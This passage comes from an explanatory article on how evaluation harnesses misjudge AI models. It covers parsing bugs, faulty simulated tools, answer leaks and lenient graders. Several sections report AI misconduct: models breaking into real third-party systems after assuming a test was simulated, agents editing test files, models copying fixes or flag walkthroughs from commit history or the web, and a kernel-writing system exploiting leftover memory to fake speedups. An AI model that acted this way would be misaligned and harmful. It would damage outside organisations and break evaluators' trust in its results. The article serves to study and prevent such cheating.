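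The corrections raised Singapore's score to 96.2% and cut its error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about 60% of the model's apparent mistakes in that run had come from the harness. The institutes do not report how much each cause contributed, and the two can combine. For example, if a token limit cuts off a reply before the final answer, a parser that takes the last number will pick up an intermediate result.

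On its own, 89.9% would have seemed a reasonable score. Teams also get different results for legitimate reasons. In the same exercise, the institutes deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, and their scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. Unless teams compare their logs, they can mistake a parsing fault that changes a score by six points for ordinary variation.

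### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Mathematics answers are harder to extract than multiple-choice letters, because the same value can be written in many ways. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models, included MATH-Hard, a test of 1,324 difficult problems. The harness looked for a fixed closing sentence containing the answer, converted the answer to a symbolic expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of correct answers that failed at each step.

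| Step | Example | What the old code did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | "he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | Found no answer, because the fixed sentence was missing |
| Convert it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only the 0 |
| Compare it with the key | 0.333333 for 1/3 | Treated the two as different |

Hugging Face replaced the old answer-extraction code with a new parser, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 submitted models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, equivalent to 61 more problems marked correct. Scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, a common convention in mathematical typesetting, and the old code could not read boxed answers. The top 20 for mathematics changed completely. Some models rose at least 200 places in the overall ranking, although its top four stayed the same.

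Users had raised the problem earlier. SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* about a large gap between the mathematics scores of two versions of a Qwen model. The leaderboard's maintainers replied that such models did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt. That was true, and a low score would have been fair in a test of following formats, but the leaderboard presented the score as a measure of mathematical ability.

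Some of the gain from Math-Verify could be false passes, since a parser that accepts more forms of an answer may also accept more wrong ones. Hugging Face does not report how often this happens. In one of its examples of a successful repair, the reply ends with a boxed 41, but the table gives the extracted answer as 4. This may be only a typing error in the table.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research, had a similar problem with numerical precision. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's maintainers report that switching to the Claude Code scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one impossible task then raised it to 95%, so about a third of the 53-point gain came from repairs to the benchmark.

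One of the grading errors came from a method meant to allow for small differences. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should usually fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation d, the standard formula for this interval is

m ± 4.30 × d × √(1 + 1/3)

If a program gave exactly the same result every time, d was zero and the interval shrank to a single number, so the grading was strictest for the most reproducible results. Anthropic mentions a case in which the expected value was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12.

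The maintainers did not notice these errors when they built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored about 20%. A grader that rejects 18% of right answers takes 17 points from an agent that is right on 95% of tasks, but less than 4 from one that is right on 20%.

For the corrected score, the maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers on the eight affected tasks by hand and changed them all to passes. They do not describe a similar search for wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and reviewing only failures can raise a score but not lower it.

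### Printing the prompt and counting unreadable replies

The simplest protection against prompt faults is to print the exact text that the harness sends and read it for a few tasks of each kind. For a scaffold, this should include every call that it makes, since map-reduce had the options in its first and last calls and lost them in between. A few lines of code can then check the remaining tasks:

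```
for task in tasks:
    prompt = build_prompt(task)
    for option in task.options:
        if option not in prompt:
            stop("missing option", task.id)
```

For a coding benchmark, the same loop can check for the function name that the tests call. The loop would have stopped on the first BBQ question in Gringras's framework test and on nearly every MBPP question in Fetanat's original run.

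It also helps to save the prompt and the model's name with each reply. Before his final analysis, Gringras removed 66 GPT-5.2 records from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because the saved prompt belonged to a different question. He also removed 2,000 records from the same test that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In his earlier post, the model labelled Gemini 3 Pro avoided sycophancy in only 6.0% of cases, and the average across models was 29.2%. Without the mislabelled records, the average is 33.8%.

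On the reading side, the harness should accept only answers that are valid for the question, and record a separate result if it finds none:

```
found = letters in "Answer: (X)" markers that are valid for this task
if found is empty:
    result = "unreadable"
else:
    result = last item in found
```

A count of unreadable replies can be misleadingly low without the restriction to valid letters. The pronoun bug would not have shown up in such a count, because the scorer found a letter in every affected reply.

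The count is most useful when broken down by model, scaffold and provider. Gringras planned to allow 2,048 tokens in scaffolded runs, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024. For Gemini 3 Pro, that limit applied to multiple-choice calls made through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. The harness could not read 3.0% of those replies, compared with 0.6% through each of Google's own two services, a difference that an average over all the models would have hidden.

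Unreadable replies can also change the size of a finding. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the share of unreadable replies rose from 0.3% with direct calls to 5.7% with map-reduce. Gringras found that the model's safety score fell by 14.7 points if these replies counted as unsafe and by 10.7 if they were left out. The right figure depends on how an evaluation should treat such replies, but a reader who sees only one won't know that a choice was made.

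A high count of unparseable replies can point to a fault in the prompt as well as the parser, since a model that never sees the answer options is unlikely to reply with a letter. Gringras found his two bugs by reading the exact text the models received and comparing how many usable replies remained after parsing.

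## Simulated tools and environments that behave wrongly

An agent evaluation needs something for the agent to act on, such as a website, a mailbox or a server. Developers usually simulate these so that, as with the mock shop described earlier, no real money moves and every attempt starts from the same state. Simulation can also save time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the tools, and about eight hours in a real sandbox (an isolated computer environment).

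### What a simulation has to get right

If an agent has to move a meeting in a simulated calendar, the tool should respond as a real calendar would, including with an error if the slot is taken. Once the meeting is moved, later lookups must show its new time. The harness must then put the meeting back before the next task.

AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an agent, includes a simulated calendar. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's harness decides whether an attack worked by checking the true state of the simulated environment. A tool that changes the state wrongly can therefore cause a wrong verdict. The maintainers' release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, list a bug in the tool for rescheduling events. If the agent gave no end time, the tool computed a wrong one, so an agent could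 call the tool sensibly and still leave the calendar wrong.

A tool's error responses are harder to imitate than its successful ones. *SynthTools* (2025) compared a language model's imitation of 20 tools with the programmed originals, and the two matched on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches arose because the imitation ran its checks in a different order, for example checking the arguments before the login. An agent would then see a different error message and might try to fix the wrong problem first.

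The reset between tasks can fail when several runs share data. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Concurrent sessions shared one calendar, so an agent could find a slot taken by another agent's meeting. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored calls to the other tools and got the same results, apart from the dates in forecasts. He could not do this for the calendar, so he graded those tasks against what the tool had shown the agent at the time.

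The same harness skipped the tool call if a reply contained both a call and a final answer. It accepted the answer and ended the run. In one experiment, the commercial models produced 469 runs without an executed tool call, 462 of them for this reason. The answer often described a tool result that the model had only predicted.

This fault also made one model look robust. Gurram replaced one argument in each agent's first tool call with a wrong one to see whether the agent would notice. Gemini-2.0-Flash had run no tool in 165 of the 175 runs he could check, so there was usually no call to corrupt, but in an earlier analysis it had seemed to reject 95% of these changes.

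### Two false signs of success in CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications with known security flaws. Each of its 40 tasks runs a copy of a real application in isolation, and the agent passes if it achieves one of the specified goals. The harness cannot observe an attack directly, so it looks for traces that a successful attack should leave. In two cases, an agent could leave the trace without succeeding. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the repairs.

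The first fault affected nine tasks. The harness searched the database's log for a particular command and took a match as proof that the database had run it. But the log also recorded commands that the database received but never ran. The repaired harness requires the agent to retrieve specific data from the database. After the repair, agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5 points.

The second fault affected three tasks in which the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The harness counted any visit to that server as a success, but the agent was on the same network and could visit it directly.

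```
# before
success = server.visits > 0

# after: the server refuses everyone except the application
success = server.visits_from(web_application) > 0
```

Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this purpose, kept passing one of the more complex tasks. Closing the server to the agent lowered success rates by up to 10 points.

If the repairs affected only those tasks, neither figure can be the effect on the overall benchmark score. Nine tasks are 22.5% of 40 and three are 7.5%, so repairing them could lower the overall score by at most 22.5 and 7.5 points. The original *CVE-Bench* also reported a success rate of only 13% for leading AI systems, and a score of 13% cannot fall by 32.5 points. The larger figures may come from a subset of tasks, a different way of counting or variation between runs. The faults produced false passes, but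 their effect on the overall score is uncertain.

Version 2.0 also repaired two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one that had left an administrator's page open to anyone. It also fixed a timing bug in which the web application and the program that checked it started together, so the verdict could depend on which was ready first.

The old version remained in use after the 2025 checklist paper described its two main faults. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, reports a 90% score, which *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists as a result on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. Unless OpenAI had repaired its own copy, some of those passes may be false. Because the test measures dangerous abilities, false passes would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

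### Live websites that changed

OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, has the opposite problem, because some of its tasks depend on live websites. To check a browser task, the harness often looked for a named element on a web page. When a site's owner changed the page, the element disappeared and even a correct attempt could fail. This broke the 13 browser tasks mentioned earlier. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the broken tasks lowered the browser score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points. Over all 369 tasks, the same loss would be about 3.5 points.

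XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months dealing with roughly 300 reported issues, only some of them in browser tasks. The benchmark's maintainers had already spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Some sites had begun requiring visitors to prove they were human, and others blocked certain locations. One site had removed the export function that a task told agents to use.

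OSWorld also had faults that did not depend on the internet. In one task, the agent had to paste an image at the cursor in a document. A set-up script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. It sometimes did so before the word processor finished loading, so the agent started from the wrong position. On some cloud machines, the word processor took a minute to open the first time, so a model's score could depend on the speed of the computer. The repaired set-up waits for the file to open.

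These repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* found that 10% of the tasks relied on live web data and that about 10% had serious errors. It also reported that the maintainers changed another 10% of the task instructions after the large update in July 2025. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, eight tasks that use Google Drive may fail during set-up because of network changes, and testers may configure them by hand or leave them out. A tester who does neither and counts all eight as failures could lose up to 2.2 points.

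The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 much longer tasks, each with many checkpoints. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, so a single broken checkpoint would fail a whole task. It would lower the partial score, which the leaderboard also reports, by much less.

WebArena avoids the problem of website redesigns by giving agents its own versions of several kinds of website. However, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these sites limited how many requests a visitor could make in a given time, which stopped agents from completing some tasks. They do not estimate how many points were lost. This fault lowers scores, unlike WebArena's lenient text matching, which raises them. It would also penalise agents that send many requests, whether or not they are less capable. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation,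 so that the tester knows about them.

### Mocked tools in safety tests

A broken tool in a safety test can make a model look safe by stopping it before it does harm. If a harmful task needs four tool calls and each mocked tool wrongly rejects 10% of sensible calls, an agent that always obeys and never retries would complete the task only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The harness would record the other 34% of runs as refusals or failures, even though the model never refused.

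Scoring rules determine whether a failed tool call counts as safe. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by government AI institutes that tested two models as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. All the tools were synthetic. For some harmless but risky tasks, an agent also failed the safety test if it could not get the tools to work. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The average safety pass rates of 46% and 23% therefore depended partly on the agents' skill with the tools and the quality of the tools themselves.

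One mocked tool, a search of the code-sharing site GitHub, did not support the query "user:dev_user", which is standard on the real site. Agents often used the real site's conventions and made no progress. Seah and colleagues improved some tools after trial runs but could not revise them all.

An unrealistic attack can also make a model look safe. Some mocked tools returned web pages or profiles containing a hidden malicious instruction, and agents sometimes copied the instruction as ordinary text without acting on it. Seah and colleagues took this as a reason to design more realistic attacks, though it could also mean that the agents resisted the attack.

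The check at the end of a run can also miss a successful attack. AgentDojo's release notes describe imprecise security checks for two attacks in its simulated workplace. In some edge cases, one attack was counted as unsuccessful even though the model had carried it out correctly. Other releases fixed several more task checks, and changes to the travel tasks led to a new benchmark version. The notes give no before-and-after scores, so the effect on published rates is unknown.

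A harmless version of each task can help distinguish refusals from failures caused by broken tools. Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark* describes a test that pairs harmful multi-step tasks with benign versions. If both versions use the same tools and the agent fails both, its failure on the harmful one is weak evidence of caution.

Faulty simulations can also exaggerate harm. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures flagged by ToolEmu to be real risks. The other 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that were false alarms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* calls this a false positive rate, a term that normally means the share of safe runs that are wrongly flagged. If ToolEmu flagged 40% of a model's runs and the same proportion held, about 28% of all its runs would be correctly flagged.

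### Models that believe they are in a simulation

A model may behave differently if it thinks its environment is simulated. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation. In one, the agent created a false identity and applied for a social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most serious cases, which occurred in exercises where Claude models had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. However, a misconfiguration in an outside partner's environment had left the internet connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

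Anthropic later found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration kept the harness from ending it. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, and also broke into systems belonging to third parties. If it had been able to end the task, it might not have broken into them.

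To study this behaviour further, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises, with an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 thought the whole environment was fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people or accounts were bots or actors.

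If a model does harm only when it thinks the setting is fake, the measured rate is

harmful runs = q × h

where q is the share of runs in which it thinks so and h is the share of those runs in which it does harm. With q at 60% and h at 50%, the rate is 30%. A more convincing simulation that lowered q to 20% would give 10% for the same model.

This calculation holds only if the belief causes the behaviour, and it may not. During the real incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The model may have used the idea of a simulation to justify what it was already going to do. In July Anthropic largely accepted the models' stated beliefs as the explanation, but it later wrote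 that its claims had been too strong.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In reruns from the original transcript, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed the rate (67%). Adding a banner to the system's output saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A mocked server without such a banner could therefore produce a much higher rate of harmful action than one with it, even if both look equally real.

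### Frozen copies and live services

A frozen mock gives every model the same test. If scores rise over six months, testers can rule out website changes as the cause, and they can rerun an old model for comparison. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark and advise against relying on sites that keep changing. After repairing OSWorld, XLANG Lab similarly recommends more controlled environments for tasks that outside changes can break.

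A mock with fixed responses handles only the situations its developers prepared for. OASIS, the safety test in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), tracks earlier tool calls and chooses a stored response that matches the agent's query. This makes runs repeatable, but a sensible query that nobody expected may get an unhelpful answer. A language model can generate the responses instead, but it may give different agents different answers to the same call. Because of this inconsistency, Seah and colleagues rewrote model-simulated tools by hand.

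A live service has none of these gaps, and it gives a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Testing on live websites also shows whether an agent can cope with them as they are today, which matters to many users. If a redesign confuses an agent, the lower score is valid. OSWorld's scores were misleading because the redesigns also broke the code that checked the agent's work.

For tests of hacking or fraud, a sealed environment is better than a live service, whose danger outweighs its realism, provided that someone checks that the environment is in fact sealed. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped to expose the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of its recent internal evaluations found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none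 led to outside systems being compromised. For tests of everyday browsing, live sites are reasonable if testers record the date and confirm shortly before each run that the tasks and their checks still work.

Testers can also run the same tasks with both simulated and real tools. Gurram did this in a small pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 tasks, covering web search, programming, calculation and reading files. The models invented tool results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.2, so a large average effect is unlikely. GPT-4.1 invented results 8.8 points less often with real tools. However, across all four models, 33 pairs of runs had different outcomes, and 23 of those pairs had diverged before any tool ran, which suggests that chance explains many of the differences.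 The pilot did not measure harmful actions, and testers could not safely repeat it with real tools for tasks such as fraud.

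## Reference answers left within the model's reach

A simulated environment can work correctly and still contain the answer to the task. The harness needs a reference solution, a test or a key to grade an agent's work. If the agent can reach one of these during the evaluation, the harness has an answer leak. Unlike a model that only answers questions and sees just its prompt, an agent can open files, run programs and often search the web.

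### Where harnesses leave answers

| Place | How an answer gets there | Why it is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the agent's environment | Someone copies a whole task folder, including the solution or a settings file that contains it | The task runs normally, and the prompt never mentions the file |
| Repository history | A recent copy of a project includes fixes made after the bug report | The history sits in a hidden folder, while the visible files show the old version |
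| Memory | The harness computes the right output before it runs the model's program | There is no file to notice, and computers routinely reuse memory without clearing it |
| Test files | The tests sit on the machine where the agent works | Hiding the tests does not stop an agent from replacing them |
| Examples in the prompt | The harness draws worked examples from the questions it is about to ask | Each example looks fine on its own |
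| Public pages | People post benchmarks, bug fixes and competition write-ups online | The page is outside the harness and may appear after the benchmark's release |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluated agents on Cybench, a set of past hacking-competition challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. One task's configuration file accidentally contained the flag, and CAISI realised that agents had found it.

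Leaks through prompt examples can be small enough to miss. If a harness picks five worked examples at random from a set of 100 questions without excluding the question being tested, 5% of prompts will contain their own answer. A model that copies the answer whenever it is there, and otherwise gets 30% right, will score 33.5%.

### Reachable answers that no model is known to have used

Finding a leak shows that a model could have reached an answer. Someone has to read the transcripts to show that the model used it. Showing that the leak changed a published score requires regrading the runs or, better, repeating them with the leak closed.

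Zhu and colleagues found that agents tested on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, could write to the folder containing its tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could still replace them with tests that always pass and score 100% without completing any job. They do not report that a model did this, so their finding is not evidence that published SWE-Lancer scores are too high.

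Models sometimes try to change tests. CAISI saw this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The agent receives the bug report and the project as it stood before the fix, and the harness runs tests on the agent's changes. Five models edited test files, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so on eight tasks. None of the edits helped, because the harness restores the original tests before grading.

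CAISI also found runs in which Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in a project's history. In these runs, it never viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on. A search for agents that opened the history would still have flagged them.

### How often models used leaked answers

CAISI had several language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rate their confidence that the agent had cheated. It reported cases with an average rating of at least 5 out of 10, and people checked every case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the review, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its developers implemented it.

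On Cybench, GPT-5 passed three times by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. These cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. These cases made up 0.1% of the logs, but two tasks out of 498 account for 0.4 points of o3's score. The highest rate in the review, 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, came from agents that crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, not from leaked answers.

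CAISI describes its rates as lower bounds and gives no rescored results. If it had counted every detected lookup as a failure, the pooled scores would have fallen by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

Another audit of Cybench found far more copying. LayerLens' *The Setup Shapes the Score* reports that the company Dreadnode examined 1,518 runs by 22 models. The models passed 41.5% of the time, and in 37.1% of those passes they retrieved a public walkthrough. That is about 15% of all runs, or roughly fifty times CAISI's rate.

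The two audits used different models, and Dreadnode used 23 challenges while CAISI used 40. The choice of models could explain much of the gap, since CAISI's logs included many older models and it caught only o3 and GPT-5 succeeding this way. LayerLens sells software for recording and inspecting runs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### How much of a score depends on the leak

Counting only clean passes, Dreadnode's average falls from 41.5% to 26.1%. This treats every model that read a walkthrough as unable to solve the challenge without it, which is probably too harsh. Let r be the reported pass rate, u the share of passes that used a leaked answer, and h the share of those that the model would have achieved anyway. Without the leak, the pass rate would be

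r × (1 − u(1 − h))

Removing every leaked pass sets h to zero. To estimate h, testers have to close the leak and run the tasks again.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" setting, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The agent was not told which runs had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all the runs, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

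Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and reran the benchmark, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If Cursor had simply discounted the 63% of passes with looked-up answers instead of rerunning the benchmark, the score would have been 32%. With Cursor's figures, the formula gives an h of about 74%, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. This assumes that the new set-up affected only those tasks and that chance differences between the runs were small.

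Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table shows some of the models at their highest tested settings.

| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
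| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The leaks changed the comparisons between models as well as their scores. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between them depended on open access. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind it.

The small drop for Opus 4.6 is evidence that Cursor's restrictions did not simply break the tasks. Newer models may still have lost some legitimate help, such as online documentation that they use better than Opus 4.6 does. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Jain reports that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

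We should not subtract Cursor's gaps from other organisations' published scores, because Cursor used old copies of the environments, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history, and other testers may already have blocked the web. Cursor also has its own private benchmark and argues for tests of that kind. But its own product, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, falling 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

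### A published score that its developer corrected

IQuestLab first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for IQuest-Coder-V1, its family of open coding models. The lab had published its transcripts, and outside researchers found that in 24.4% of the runs the model had copied the answer from the project's commit history. A commenter on Hacker News thought the lab had probably overlooked the problem, since a lab trying to hide it would be unlikely to have released the transcripts.

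According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated environment images that still contained the later commits. It reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected figure without discussing the leak. The original score would have put the model above every other model in the report's comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. The corrected score puts it level with Gemini 3 Pro and just behind GPT-5.1.

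In this case, the answers were reachable, the model used them, and the published score changed. The model copied in 24.4% of runs, or 122 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the score fell by only 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. If all 122 runs had passed, the model would have solved nearly four-fifths of those tasks without copying, close to the estimate for Opus 4.8. This figure is also approximate because the two evaluations may differ by chance.

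### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

KernelBench tests how well models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The harness runs a trusted version of each operation and the model's kernel on the same input, then compares their outputs and running times. Besides having weak correctness tests, the harness left the trusted version's output in the processor's memory, where the model's kernel could read it. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do no work among the common ways of exploiting the benchmark. Such a kernel can appear both correct and extremely fast, because the harness reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

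In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write and improve kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that it matched or beat the standard PyTorch version on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup across all tasks was 1.34 times, but the company's project page advertised speedups of up to 381 times.

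Outsiders could not reproduce the results. Within days, Sakana issued a correction saying that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Ha told Nikkei Asia that he expected the real improvement to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

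Sakana's method probably made the leak worse. In each round, the system gave the language models up to five kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. A kernel that did no work but falsely passed the check would have appeared last, as the fastest example. This kind of search can therefore spread an exploit found by chance to many later kernels.

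In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times, which is within Ha's range. They excluded tasks for every kind of loophole they had identified, including bad task design, so the memory leak's share of the drop is unknown.

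The 1.49 is also not a corrected version of the original 1.34, because one is an average and the other a median, and false speedups affect an average much more. One false 100x speedup among 200 tasks adds about 0.5 to an ordinary average but hardly moves the median.

### When looking up the answer is legitimate

In some jobs, an agent that finds and applies an existing fix deserves to pass, since programmers routinely look things up. If a company runs an old version of a library and asks an agent to remove a bug, the library's developers may already have published a fix. Using theirs is quicker and probably safer than writing a new one, so a benchmark for this kind of maintenance should allow web access.

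People usually cite SWE-bench scores as evidence that a model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. CAISI points out that an agent working on a current problem cannot look up how someone else solved it. An agent that passes by finding the official fix has shown that it can search, a real skill that won't help when no fix exists. Documentation and discussions of similar bugs are different because they would also be available for a new bug.

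Whether a hacking test should let models search the web depends on the threat it measures. Real attackers can read public analyses of known flaws, so a test of how much damage a model could do with such flaws has reason to allow them, and cutting off the web could make the model look safer than it is. However, a flag copied from a competition write-up is weak evidence about real attacks, because companies don't publish walkthroughs that contain their secrets. On CVE-Bench, CAISI now lets agents download and inspect the target's source code, but forbids them to look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

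A retrieved answer can make a score misleading even if the model broke no rule. CAISI's earlier Cybench prompts did not tell models to avoid walkthroughs. CAISI's *Background* therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood. Testers who care about both solving problems and finding answers can publish one score with access to existing answers and one without it, as Cursor did.

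Evaluators should at least state what access they allowed the model. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so the centre learned of the difference by reading the others' transcripts.

### Closing the leaks

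The surest way to protect tests and answer keys is to grade on a separate machine. The agent's machine never contains them, and the harness copies the agent's finished work to a fresh machine that does, so the agent can't read or replace them. Restoring the original tests before grading takes less work and defeated the edits that CAISI saw, but the agent can still read any tests left on its machine.

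Grading elsewhere would not have fixed KernelBench, because the model's own program runs during grading. There, the order of the steps matters:

```
clear_memory()
result = run(submission, inputs)     # no right answer exists yet
save(result)
expected = run(reference, inputs)
passed = close_enough(result, expected)
```

The harness has to clear the memory before every trial, or the expected output from one trial may still be there during the next. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to remove all data left over from earlier tasks.

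Testers can delete a repository's later history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing everything after the original bug report, so the agent keeps the earlier history that a programmer would have had. Cursor's sealed harness removes the whole history and restores it only for scoring. This is easier to get right, but it also removes legitimate clues about why the code looks as it does.

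Even with the history deleted, an agent may be able to download a newer version of the project. Blocking the network prevents this, but some tasks require installing software. Cursor's harness therefore sends all traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each request, and permits only approved package registries, the services that distribute software libraries. But CAISI had seen models use a package manager to install the latest version of a library and read the fixed code. Cursor's sealed scores may therefore still include some answers that models looked up, and Jain acknowledges that the control is "best-effort".

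CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. For hacking evaluations, it allows package installation and a list of approved sites, because it saw agents use the web legitimately to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. A copy of the package registry frozen at the date of the bug report would let coding agents install packages without exposing later fixes. Under any access policy, the harness should log every request, including those it refuses, so evaluators can check whether models are looking for answers and whether the block works.

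Marker strings can catch leaks that nobody anticipated. The developer puts a long random string in every answer file, and the harness searches each run for it:

```
for run in runs:
    if MARKER in run.transcript or MARKER in run.submission:
        flag_for_review(run)
```

A match is strong evidence that the agent opened an answer file, but the lack of one proves little, because the agent may have read only part of the file or found the same solution on a page without the marker. A marker also would not have exposed the leak in KernelBench, where the answer was a block of numbers in memory.

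Telling models not to look up answers is easy but unreliable. LayerLens reports that Dreadnode's anti-cheating prompts reduced shortcuts for most models but made things worse for four. An unenforced rule also puts models that obey it at a disadvantage. CAISI recommends checking transcripts for violations and discarding the runs that contain them, or marking those runs as failures if violations are common.

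## Graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

A score can be wrong even after every leak is closed if the grader can't distinguish good work from bad. Most graders search the reply for expected text, compare the final state of the environment with the right one, run tests on a program, or have a language model judge the work. All four methods can accept wrong work and reject right work.

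### Matching text

The simplest grader passes a reply if it contains the expected answer. This works well when a correct reply has extra words, but it also passes a reply that lists several answers, including the expected one, or a reply that says "not refundable" when the expected answer is "refundable".

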